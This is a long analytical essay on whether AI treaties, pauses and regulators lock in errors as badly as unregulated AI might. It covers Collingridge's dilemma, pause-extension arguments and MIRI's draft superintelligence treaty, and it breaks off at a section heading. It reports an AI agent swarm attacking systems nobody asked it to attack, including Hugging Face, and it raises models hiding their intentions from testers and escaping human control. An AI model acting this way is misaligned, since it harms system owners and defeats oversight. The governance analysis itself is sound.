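# Irreversibility in AI governance: do new treaties and institutions lock in errors as much as unregulated AI does?

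## What is in dispute, and what counts as irreversible

Governments, AI companies and campaigners disagree about whether to set up new treaties and regulators for advanced AI now or wait until they understand it better. Those who would wait argue that institutions are hard to undo, so a treaty or agency based on a wrong guess about AI could do harm for decades. Those who would act now argue that some of the harms AI might do could not be undone either, and that proof of them may come too late to act on. A third camp wants governments to start by acquiring trained staff, testing laboratories and powers to demand information, and to write rules that expire unless legislators renew them. All sides appeal to irreversibility, but they often mean different things by it.

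In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called for the industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI systems had begun to help build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second is that during a test at OpenAI, a rival company, a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei fears the same behaviour from a more capable swarm.

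### Three senses of "irreversible"

Death is physically impossible to undo. The AI harm that worries people most in this debate, loss of control, is irreversible in the same way. AI systems would act against human wishes and people could no longer stop them, and in the worst versions humans would go extinct. The system in question is usually a superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. No institution is irreversible in quite this way, since people can physically stop doing whatever they have agreed to do, but an institution's effects can be. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived only a few years later, and he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, though he has an interest in saying so. If he is even partly right, leaving a treaty that had delayed medical research for three years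 would not bring back the patients who died in those years.

People could repair other kinds of damage but may not be willing to do what repair requires. Amodei thinks that within six to twelve months a stronger swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Engineers could in principle clean or replace every infected machine, but someone would have to pay for the work, and they might not finish before the next attack. A national AI regulator can be hard to remove for political reasons. A parliament has the legal power to abolish it, but by then companies have paid for compliance departments, officials have made careers there, and the people who fought for the law will fight to keep it. When the European Commission announced in autumn 2025 that it meant to revise the EU's AI Act, which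 had not yet come fully into force, groups that had worked for the law warned that Europe would lose hard-won protections, as Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser recount in The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*.

People can undo some errors without much difficulty, but too slowly for it to matter. Suppose engineers need a year to find and fix a dangerous fault in a model, and the model helps to build a successor every month. By the time they have the fix, the faulty model is twelve generations old and its descendants may have inherited the fault. Treaties can also be too slow to correct. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to greet another tree. Four years earlier, he writes, AI models could hardly write one sensible line of code, and now they write most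 of the leading AI companies' software. If the members of a treaty need four years to agree on an amendment, they can formally correct its errors, but the correction will address outdated technology.

It makes sense to call something irreversible if people cannot undo it, or if undoing it would be so difficult or slow that nobody will. Irreversibility is then a matter of degree, except where reversal is physically impossible. Calling a treaty irreversible is therefore a much weaker claim than calling extinction irreversible, and an argument that moves from one to the other needs to justify the step. It also needs to distinguish an arrangement from its effects. Repealing a bad rule within a year may not bring back the companies it drove out of business, and switching off a bad AI system, which may take only a minute, may not undo the harm it has already done.

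### Two ways to be wrong

A government that has to decide about AI before it knows much may build an institution that proves unnecessary or badly designed for the danger that appears, or it may fail to build one that proves necessary. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser describe a similar choice between acting now, perhaps with ineffective rules aimed at the wrong goals, and waiting, which gives up the chance to govern the technology at all. A government can also make both mistakes at once. When steam trains were new, they write, the authorities feared that passengers would suffocate at speeds above 20 miles an hour and paid too little attention to the much greater danger of exploding boilers.

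Which mistake people fear more depends a good deal on which one they expect to be able to correct. Someone who thinks AI will cause ordinary harms, such as fraud, bias and accidents, expects courts and legislators to deal with them as they appear, much as they have with other technologies. That person worries more about creating an agency that outlives its purpose. Someone who thinks AI could escape human control worries more about that loss of control, because later governments can reform a clumsy agency only if those governments still exist. Precedent does not settle the matter. Robinson and Üzümcü (2026), in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, argue that because the world has governed nuclear weapons and infectious diseases, it must now govern AI. A sceptic can accept the history and still doubt that anyone yet knows enough about AI to govern it the same way.

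Each side can also claim to preserve what economists call option value, the value of being able to decide later, when more is known. Waiting leaves open the choice to regulate, while halting development leaves open the choice to build. But either choice can be lost in the meantime, because the technology may spread too far to control, or a halt may gain defenders who resist lifting it.

Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser reject the whole contrast as a fallacy. They argue that it assumes a society has only one chance to regulate AI, when people make regulations and can change them as they learn. This is a good answer to anyone who treats every new rule as permanent, but a weaker one to someone who fears a catastrophe that leaves no one to do the learning. It also depends on legislators revisiting their rules, and Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser admit that legislators tend not to. Political agreement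 is hard to win and governing bodies prefer stability to revision, so rules are more likely to persist than to be revisited, even when the evidence no longer supports them.

### Lock-in and path dependence

Social scientists call it path dependence when early choices make it harder to switch to alternatives later. Path dependence can lead to lock-in, where an arrangement persists even after most people would choose otherwise.

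Suppose AI companies must have their models tested under one of two standards, A or B. B is the better test and is worth 10 units more to each company that uses it. Each company also gains 1 unit for every other company on the same standard, because auditors, insurers and customers know how to read the results. A newcomer will therefore choose A whenever A has over ten more users than B. If B became available only after twelve companies had adopted A, the thirteenth would choose A, and so would every company after it. They would all be better off if they moved to B together, but none would gain by moving alone.

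The same reasoning applies whether A is a regulation or a technology. Once hospitals and banks have reorganised their work around a particular AI system, each has reasons to keep it that don't depend on whether it was the best choice originally. But an agency may survive for fifty years because people still want it, so survival alone doesn't show lock-in. One also has to show that most people would now prefer something else and cannot switch to it.

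### Collingridge's dilemma

The best-known account of why societies get stuck with technologies comes from the British scholar David Collingridge's 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early in the life of a technology, people can still control it, but they do not know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, quotes him on what happens later: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Costly and slow are the two weaker senses of irreversible, and Collingridge thought they were enough to put societies in trouble, even if a technology could still physically be withdrawn.

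*Social Control of Technological Risks* explains why the effects of a technology become known late. A young technology is still changing, and its effects show only once people have turned it into products, deployed them widely and built them into social and economic life. The same process makes the technology hard to change, because altering one part then means altering many others that depend on it. Collingridge called this entrenchment, and Genus and Stirling compare it with what the economist Brian Arthur described as technological lock-in.

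Collingridge's example of the "hedging circle" shows how planners can entrench a technology while believing they are only being careful. Energy planners who fear a shortage assume generous growth in demand and build large power stations to meet it. Consumers then use more because supply is plentiful. Demand rises as forecast, and the planners conclude they were right to build, although building the stations helped create the demand.

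Because he did not think anyone could predict a technology's effects early on, he mostly advised decision-makers to stay able to change course. He told them to prefer options with a low control cost, meaning the cost of applying a remedy if the decision proves mistaken. Where they cannot know that cost in advance, they should choose options with low fixed costs, so that they lose less if they abandon them. They should also prefer choices that are insensitive to error, where people would discover a mistake quickly and lose little from it. And they should keep several technical options alive, ideally in many small units instead of a few very large ones, even though this means giving up some economies of scale. He listed long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure as warning signs of inflexibility, and found them in nuclear power, high-rise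 housing, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle.

Collingridge was writing about technologies, but his questions also apply to institutions. A world treaty with its own inspectorate would take years to negotiate and would be a single very large unit. Frontier AI (the most capable models at any given time) also comes in very large units, because a few companies train it in huge, expensive data centres. Collingridge thought competition between firms or countries made it harder to change course, because rivals concentrate on getting further along one path and stop looking for others. Genus and Stirling report his general rule that people ought to avoid decisions they cannot take in small steps. Building a superintelligence and banning it worldwide both look like such decisions, so the rule gives a reason to distrust both but does not help much in choosing between them.

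### What was on the table in late 2026

The proposals under discussion at the time differ widely in how hard they would be to back out of. The most sweeping is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, that would ban superintelligence.

At the UN General Assembly in September, a group of leaders made a less drastic request in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of the Republic of Finland published on their behalf on 21 September. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 21 countries and the European Commission back the call, and that they want mandatory testing of frontier models and possibly an international oversight body. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that the heads of several AI companies asked the Security Council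 for common testing standards that same week, while President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

By then, company leaders had also made promises, or at least announced intentions. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, reported that Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had all said AI development needed to slow down. The only firm commitment in Amodei's September plan was that Anthropic would give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its employees. His other two steps, coordination among companies in democracies and then among governments worldwide, depend on others. At the end of the month, six AI companies signed an accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as voluntary.

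On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment (how reliably the model acts as its developers intend). The company will also try waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier-advancing model for research on making models more capable, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The delay is the easiest of all these measures to reverse because it is Anthropic's own decision, which is also why it restrains no one else. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposes legislation that would include speed limits on recursive self-improvement.

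Under national licensing, governments would make the decision. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning think tank, wants every country to require companies to guarantee that a system is safe and controllable before they develop it and again before they release it. The United States has no formal requirement this strict, whatever its officials do in practice. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports that President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary review of models before release. He had revoked his predecessor's AI order 17 months earlier, on his first day in office.

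## The case that new institutions lock in errors

Critics expect the measures that would restrain AI companies most, such as strict licensing or a worldwide ban, to be the hardest to end. Some of these critics think AI is dangerous. Dean Ball, the lead writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in September 2025 that superintelligence would probably arrive within twenty years, and he takes the threat of AI-assisted bioweapons seriously. But he fears that governments acting before they understand the technology will lock in the wrong arrangement and "bring about the world that we do not want". Other critics resist new institutions for different reasons, some of which apply to almost any regulator and some only to a worldwide ban.

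### How a short pause becomes a long one

In 2023, when campaigners were asking governments to halt the training of the largest AI models, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett considered what would follow if they succeeded. He put the chance of an indefinite pause at between 10% and 50%. He defined such a pause as legal restrictions that delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years and have no fixed end date, though they need not last forever. He defined advanced AI as systems that can do nearly all human intellectual work cheaply. His estimate includes bans that legislators mean to be open-ended from the start, so it doesn't measure how likely a six-month pause, once begun, is to become permanent. Barnett offered no calculation to support this wide range.

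He saw three ways it could happen. Governments could ban advanced AI outright because they fear it, as many have banned human cloning. They could extend a pause meant to be short, as Germany did when its three-month moratorium on nuclear power in 2011 grew into a phase-out. Or they could allow AI in principle but set conditions so strict that no company can meet them.

Barnett thought a temporary pause would be extended by default. Suppose legislators halt AI development until companies prove that their next models are safe. Passing every test would not prove this, because a model might hide its intentions from the testers. Barnett doubted that companies could meet such a standard in six months, and thought it might take them decades. Meanwhile, chips and algorithms would keep improving, so lifting the pause would release a bigger jump in capability than the one that first alarmed legislators.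 This jump would grow as the pause went on, giving them more reason to extend it. The pause would also attract supporters who had never cared about its original purpose, such as workers afraid of losing their jobs.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares the decision to launch a superintelligence with getting into cold water. Someone who has resolved to swim may put it off day after day, because people give far more weight to immediate drawbacks than to distant ones. Officials could postpone a launch forever even without this bias. If the people in charge are never very old or very ill, they can wait a few decades for a safer launch, and by then other healthy people, who can also wait, will have replaced them. Bostrom thinks competition among developers would probably prevent endless delay. He worries more about a single dominant developer,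 or an international body with wide discretion over timing.

In *This Time Is Always Different* (July 2026), the economist Robin Hanson writes that he knows of no committee that had the power to block a change until it looked good and then allowed it. He says committees have "typically just blocked change indefinitely", and that where the change came later, outside forces brought it about. If he is right, a worldwide ban would be more likely to last than a national one, since no country outside it could go ahead and show the others the benefits. But he names no committees in that passage, and one of Barnett's own examples, the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research (which combines genetic material from different organisms), ended quickly.

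Some supporters of a slowdown answer that a pause is not a mistake if it lasts because the danger does. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. Under the proposal, called Plan A, the United States and China would agree to slow down and would check on each other. The pause could continue indefinitely if researchers had still not learned how to make AI reliably do what people intend, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Barnett's argument works against people who openly accept an indefinite pause only if the pause continues when the danger has passed or never existed. That could easily happen, because officials would still be waiting for proof they might never get. One commenter on *AI pause will likely backfire* argues that the temporary pause by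 a few countries is a straw man, because advocates want a stopgap while governments build stronger international regulation. The pause would then end once that regulation was in place, but the regulation itself might continue with no natural end point.

Vested interests also grow when nobody pauses. A company that races ahead acquires investors, suppliers and customers who would lose money if a later government restricted it. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a defence of Plan A from July 2026, argues that by default one company wins the race and ends up with the share of the world's income that now goes to workers. Such a company would be very hard to regulate. A government that waits may therefore not be able to act later, though a pause could still be hard to lift.

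### Why a regulator's reach would grow

Hanson made a separate argument about prices in September 2026. He estimates that the cost of getting AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen roughly tenfold a year over the past four years, though he says the factor could be anywhere from three to thirty. At tenfold a year, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost $1 million in three years and $1,000 in six. At threefold, it would still fall to about $1.4 million in six years.

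To keep a dangerous capability out of reach, a regulator has to watch everyone who can afford it. At first that might be a handful of American and Chinese companies, and a treaty between the two countries might be enough. Later the regulator would have to watch many more companies and governments, and eventually kinds of computer that nobody had thought of as AI hardware. Hanson adds that no natural line separates AI from other software. If a law covers the designs developers use now, they may find others that work just as well, and the regulator will have to widen its definition.

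One way to avoid this would be to regulate only the most powerful systems and stop regulating older ones as they fall behind. Hanson thinks this would work only if the rules didn't hold the leaders back much. If the best systems are kept from improving, more developers will catch up with them each year, and the regulator will have to cover them all.

Hanson also doubts that regulators would do only what the technology required. Agencies have often expanded their remit even when neither public opinion nor the technology was changing. He thinks regulation works best on concrete harms in a stable setting, and worst on broad fears about something that may change a great deal, because regulation tends to block the change. The fear of AI escaping control had become less vague after the attack on Hugging Face, but the technology was far from stable. Hanson does accept that a bad enough problem can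 justify an unreliable remedy.

His price figures are for using AI, and the price of using a model can fall faster than the price of building one. A regulator could control who trains the most capable models without tracking everyone who uses them. Plan A takes roughly this approach. Chip factories, their customers and data centres would register with governments and accept inspections, which *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares to US regulation of Xanax, an anxiety drug. An advanced AI chip such as the H100 costs about $40,000, so ordinary phones and laptops do not contain one. Joining many small chips together to train a model works badly. The largest training run that developers have spread over separate sites reached only about a thousandth of the scale of a leading model, even though it used AI chips. Plan A estimates that training one leading model would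 take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world.

This is a good answer for the next few years. But the same defence includes the concession that if production of consumer hardware were heading for about twice its current level, governments might have to cap it or make manufacturers redesign their chips so that nobody could train AI on them. At present growth rates, production would reach that level in the mid-2030s. Rules that began with a few chip factories could then extend to laptops within about ten years, much as Hanson predicts. The estimate also assumes that a dangerous model will still need as much computing power as a leading model does now. If better algorithms cut that requirement to a tenth, half a percent to one percent of the world's devices would be enough.

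Legislators can limit scope growth by giving a regulator a narrow mandate. Wiblin's guest Ball, for example, would apply rules for catastrophic risk to companies that spend heavily on research and development, instead of to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Companies already track that spending for tax purposes, and a rule based on it would not come to cover laptops as chips became cheaper. Ball opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, in 2024 but supported its successor, SB 53, which makes large developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Scope growth is therefore a better argument for narrow mandates than for having none. But a mandate can stay narrow only if its purpose is modest. If a small company with cheap chips can build something catastrophic, a law that covers only the biggest spenders will miss it, and legislators will have to either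 accept the gap or widen the law.

### When bad design hardens

Ball worries that regulation "invites path dependency". A government agency set up to guard against AI that escapes human control might restrict open models, which anyone can download and run. If the greater danger turns out to be that a few companies have too much power, the agency will have suppressed something that might have spread that power. Ball says he doesn't know whether open models will prove good or bad, and he gives that as a reason for governments not to take big steps yet. He also expects industries and professions to capture any central AI regulator and use it to protect jobs, and he sees signs of this in laws that restrict AI in mental health care.

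*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) extends the point to nearly all legislation aimed at a particular technology. It argues that such laws protect established companies, discourage experiments and leave behind "bespoke but brittle rules". It recommends relying instead on the common law, the general principles that judges develop from case to case, which long predate AI and can adapt to it. This is appealing when nobody knows what the next problem will be. But courts mostly act after someone has been harmed and sued, so they are much better suited to faulty products than to a catastrophe that leaves no one able to sue.

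Séb Krier, who used to work on policy for the British government, made a similar complaint about Plan A. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's rebuttal, quotes him as saying that the plan "bakes in too much" and leaves too little room for trial and error. The group answers that slowing down would give companies and governments ten more years for trial and error, and that its rules on publishing research would let outsiders learn from the results. Hanson, by contrast, thinks that people learn to control AI mainly by building and using it. Even if the group is right about experiments with AI, experimenting with the treaty would be much harder, because Washington and Beijing would have to agree on each change.

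Bostrom's list of what could go wrong is the longest, with fourteen ways a pause, or just a campaign for one, could do harm beyond delaying AI's benefits. He gives no probabilities. He still thinks a brief pause could do a lot of good after developers have a very powerful system and before they release it widely.

Several of the fourteen concern timing. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another when they need it. If campaigners call for a pause, nobody listens and no disaster follows, the public may stop believing them. A pause could also leave people facing the dangers of existing AI for longer, without the more advanced AI that might have helped to reduce them. By late 2026 it was harder to argue that any pause would come too early, given what AI agents had already done. Any warning that turns out to be premature damages credibility, so that risk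 can't be a reason for never giving one.

Other items on Bostrom's list describe AI development moving elsewhere. Researchers might work in secret or move to less scrupulous companies and less cooperative countries. If a national ban exempted the armed forces, work would shift from civilian laboratories to military ones, where the public sees less and the aims are more destructive. Countries that signed a treaty might cheat, or come into conflict over accusations of cheating. Even a failed campaign for a pause could make matters worse by drawing governments' attention to AI's strategic value. A worldwide agreement with thorough inspections would prevent some of this, as Bostrom acknowledges, but it would also be the arrangement most likely to become permanent, because development could not continue anywhere.

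What Ball calls safety theatre could happen under almost any regulator. Companies would fill in forms, useful products would arrive later, and people who might have worked on real dangers would spend their time on compliance. Even a simple disclosure law can have this effect. Ball still thinks disclosure rules are worth having, because they make companies think seriously about their risks and put their plans on record. But someone also has to be able to judge whether those plans are any good.

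Pausing AI also risks creating an overhang. According to AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, an overhang can build up when an outside cause, such as regulation or war, halts a technology while its inputs keep improving. For AI, those inputs are mainly chips and algorithms. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* says the price of computing power falls by 30% a year, so a company that waited ten years could buy about 35 times as much for the same money. When the pause ended, AI could advance very suddenly, and people would have no experience of the stages in between. At worst, Bostrom writes, the pause might last until someone could run a dangerous model on consumer hardware, and by then nobody could control it.

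The AI Futures Project has tried to deal with this in Plan A. If the deal collapsed, the two sides would destroy the computing capacity built since it began. Each could use remote switches controlled by its rival, or put new data centres in third countries, where the rival could destroy them with less risk of starting a war. This might remove much of the hardware overhang if both sides went through with it, but it could not erase what researchers had learned in the meantime, which Plan A would require them to publish. A supporter of the plan concedes in *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* that an ineffective pause could leave the world worse off, with political support used up, a technical lead gone and more computing power available. The supporter still thinks that even a simple slowdown would probably be better than none.

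Bostrom also expects political damage. A pause might cause a recession and make people gloomier and more hostile to one another, and enforcing it might require a control apparatus that pushed the world towards totalitarianism. Campaigners might turn to violence, and AI companies might band together, play down the risks and sideline safety researchers. But the companies already have a commercial reason to play down risks, so it is hard to say how much of that damage a campaign would add.

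The last item is the one Barnett feared, a brief moratorium that becomes what Bostrom calls a "de facto permaban". It doesn't fit well with some of the others. A pause that never ends never releases its overhang, and a pause that rivals easily evade is unlikely to keep superintelligence from the world forever. So it would be wrong to add up the fourteen dangers as if one pause could suffer from all of them. Many are ways for a pause to fail, and a failed pause isn't necessarily worse than an uninterrupted race. Bostrom also mentions that a campaign for a pause could do good without achieving one, for instance by bringing more money into safety research.

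### The people who would die waiting

Lifting a pause would not bring back the patients who died because of it, and there could be many of them. Bostrom puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year, and hopes that superintelligence could prevent most of them. The number of deaths a delay would cause depends on how far he is right. If AI would eventually prevent one death in ten, reaching that point a year later would mean roughly six million more deaths. New treatments take years to test and distribute, so many of these deaths would come after the pause, among patients who would have lived if a treatment had arrived a year earlier.

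Bostrom often accepts a high risk of catastrophe because of numbers on this scale. His model weighs the years of life that AI might add against the risk that it kills everyone, but it counts only the interests of people who are already alive. In a preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he acknowledges that a full answer would have to consider other important factors, and the paper leaves future generations for later work. Someone who also counts future generations can agree that each death is irreversible and still want to wait.

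A slowdown also need not delay all medical progress. Under Plan A, companies would keep building and selling AI up to an agreed level of ability, and Plan A still expects the economy to roughly double every year. If that is anywhere near right, many cures would arrive during the slowdown. The forecast is extremely optimistic, and Plan A makes it in defense of its own proposal, but even if it is wrong, patients lose only what the rules delay. A law that makes companies publish their safety plans may delay hardly anything, while a permanent worldwide ban on superintelligence would deprive patients of every treatment that only a superintelligence could have discovered.

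### Which institutions the case counts against

Bostrom thinks the safest kind of pause is one in which a leading company uses some of its lead to take extra precautions. This requires no new agency, and the pause ends when a competitor catches up. Anthropic's six-week training delay is a small example, though it is hard to say whether the company had a lead to use. When Bostrom was writing, he thought whichever company led was only a few months ahead.

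A moratorium imposed by a government could last longer, and would bring more bureaucracy and more risk of military control. Bostrom thinks much depends on how it came about. Officials who introduced it for practical reasons can drop it on the same basis, but a mass movement that has made the idea of superintelligence shameful will be harder to satisfy. A worldwide prohibition is the most likely to become permanent. He still sees room for a more limited version, in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a set period while inspectors check that the biggest data centres are idle.

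Safety theatre, capture by interest groups and path dependency can spoil any institution, even a small office that only collects reports. Regulators that try to keep a capability out of everyone's hands, whether national or global, also risk growing in scope. Overhang and lost cures matter only if the rules slow AI down, and more so the longer the delay. Outside competitors might force a ban to end unless it covers the whole world.

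Some of the critics accept this. Ball supports transparency rules and legal protection for whistleblowers because he thinks they would help in almost any future. Although Barnett feared an indefinite pause, he was sympathetic to licences for deploying powerful AI and to requiring AI companies to carry liability insurance.

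## The case that waiting is the greater risk

People who want new AI institutions now can admit that agencies sometimes outlive their purpose. They think a society can survive that mistake but might not survive failing to build a necessary institution in time. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), Andrea Miotti urges governments to ban superintelligence "instead of waiting for another warning shot". Miotti runs ControlAI, which campaigns for such a ban. Some harms from AI would leave nobody able to correct anything afterwards. These may come with little warning, and the institutions that might prevent them take years to build. Supporters conclude that governments have to start building before anyone can prove that the danger is real.

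### Why proof may come too late

In *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, former British defence secretary Des Browne compares superintelligence with the first nuclear test. Some of the scientists who built the bomb worried that it might set the atmosphere on fire. They did the calculation, found this extraordinarily unlikely and went ahead. Browne says AI scientists can't offer similar reassurance, because they know of no way to control a system more intelligent than they are. A bomb also can't copy itself or resist being switched off. These are reasons to calculate the risk before building superintelligence, but not knowing how to control a system doesn't show that it will do harm.

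Nobody knows how close such a failure is, either. In his talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, Aaron Scher (2025) compares AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog. The driver knows the edge is getting nearer but can't see where it is, and so should brake. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published the institute's draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They point out that developers can't reliably predict what a model will be able to do before they train it, and that progress sometimes jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for a given result about sevenfold, a gain that would ordinarily take roughly two years.

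There have been some warnings, though, so it is too strong to say that catastrophe would come without any. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI announced it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the most dangerous rating in its own safety framework, in one of its models. The attack on Hugging Face was another warning. But nobody can tell from these incidents how much further AI can safely go, and people who disagreed about the danger beforehand can interpret the same incident in opposite ways.

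Institutions are slow to build. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before signing the START nuclear treaty in 1991. AI inspectors would like chips that report how their owners use them and that even a government can't secretly tamper with. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that these chips would take two to five years to develop.

Monitoring AI development also gets harder while governments wait. According to Scher and colleagues, better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. If a dangerous model took 10,000 advanced chips today, at that rate it would take about 40 in five years. Intelligence agencies could probably find a site with 10,000 chips but would struggle to find one with fewer than a hundred. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) thinks monitoring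 could become impossible within a few years, and that terrorists might eventually be able to build such systems too.

Hanson used a similar trend to argue that a regulator's reach would have to keep growing. The two arguments are compatible. A government that starts early has fewer sites to watch, but the number will still grow unless the government also stops the research that makes AI cheaper to build. This is why MIRI's treaty would restrict research as well as chips.

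In a 2026 essay, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, set out the basic argument for acting early. He argues that making AI safe takes time, and that if developers don't have enough time at each stage to make sure the next generation of systems won't destroy humanity, eventually one will. Someone could reject this argument by denying that any such scenario is realistic. But in his view, anyone who accepts that some are, and still opposes any serious slowdown, has in effect decided that "our plan is to die" in those scenarios.

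This argument is hard to answer on its own terms, but it is narrow. It leaves out how likely those scenarios are, and it doesn't show that any slowdown governments could actually arrange would work. Carlsmith concedes both points, and he believes that some slowdowns would do more harm than good, particularly if they concentrated power. Most of all, he wants governments to build the ability to restrain AI if stronger evidence shows they need to. Within a country, he would make it illegal for a company to risk everyone's lives until a neutral body had certified its safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe. He thinks safety cases for AI should be at least as detailed as the ones regulators require for nuclear power and commercial flight.

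Others want restrictions immediately. When the heads of state published their call for control of frontier AI in September 2026, Mark Brakel (2026) responded for the Future of Life Institute with *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self-improvement*. That month, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported on bills in the United States and Britain to prohibit superintelligence altogether. Browne wants Britain to pass its own ban and then recruit other countries. The need to start early supports all of these proposals about equally, so it can't by itself justify choosing the most drastic one.

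### What the MIRI treaty would do

The draft treaty would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times as many to train. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, developers would have to submit their code and data in advance, use only techniques on an approved list, and get written permission from American and Chinese on-site inspectors. Smaller runs would need no permission.

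To enforce this, governments would have 120 days to register every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and move it into a monitored facility if it wasn't already in one. Owners would keep their chips and could still use them remotely. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one, so someone with a set small enough to go unregistered could not easily train anything forbidden. Inspectors might install cameras, measure electricity use and rerun samples of the work that operators declared. They might also limit how fast groups of chips can exchange data, because training a model requires far more data exchange than running a finished one. New chips would be easier to track because, Scher thinks, about three factories make the main component of nearly all of them.

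The research ban would cover work that makes general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train, methods of training across scattered sites, and better AI chips. Members could not fund, teach or publish any of this work. They would check on one another by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work, placing auditors in some organisations and offering asylum to whistleblowers. The leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, so monitoring them may be easier than it sounds. But a few people with ordinary computers can do some kinds of research, and Scher called verifying the ban one of the plan's weak points.

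Under the treaty, people could keep using existing models, although nobody could retrain them with more than 10²³ operations. Companies could still develop self-driving cars, medical diagnosis tools and drug discovery software, and the treaty's technical body could let them exceed the training limits for this work. Some of the cures that critics of a pause fear losing could therefore still arrive, but those that depend on a more capable general system would have to wait.

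The United States and China would govern the treaty through an Executive Council in which each has a veto. The two could amend it by themselves, since other members may recommend changes but not vote on them. This should make errors quicker to correct than in a treaty that needs every member's consent, as long as the two countries agree on what the errors are. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. All members would meet every three years to review how the treaty was working.

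The treaty has no end date. Its drafters want the halt to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which they think might take decades. The conditions they suggest for lifting it include a research field with a years-long record of solving alignment problems, a settled consensus that its methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a single, globally monitored project to build superintelligence. Leaders might add others, such as a solution to mass unemployment. The treaty's articles contain none of these conditions. The halt would end only when both governments agreed to end it, so either could prolong it by refusing.

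A country could withdraw from the treaty with twelve months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk. The wording comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires only 90 days. Before leaving, the country would have to hand over or disable its large groups of chips and its equipment for making advanced chips. If it tried to build a superintelligence after leaving, the remaining members could still enforce the ban by sabotaging its data centres or, as a last resort, bombing them. The drafters say the duties they place on a departing country go beyond anything they readily found in earlier treaties.

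MIRI's draft treaty makes withdrawal difficult on purpose, because one country's departure could restart the AI race. MIRI also accepts that bans are usually a poor way to handle dangerous technology, and that this one would give up useful AI, end the United States' lead and create powers that governments could abuse. But the critics worry about officials who wait for proof they may never get, and that worry applies fully to this draft. Carlsmith opposes very high standards for lifting a halt, such as a formal proof of safety or a near-universal consensus, because people remain exposed to other dangers, including engineered pandemics, while they wait. He would rather have a regulator decide at each new level of capability whether to go on. Someone can accept his reasons for slowing down and still reject MIRI's terms for starting again.

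Part of the draft is already out of date. It concentrates on training because it assumes, as of August 2025, that existing models couldn't do much to speed up the creation of superintelligence. If such models came to exist, it says, governments would have to control how people run AI as well as how companies train it, which would require more invasive measures. A year later, Amodei wrote that AI systems had begun to help build their successors. People who favour acting early can argue that one year's delay has made the necessary treaty more invasive. Opponents can reply that nobody should sign a treaty of unlimited duration if its assumptions hold for only a year.

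### How far each harm could be undone

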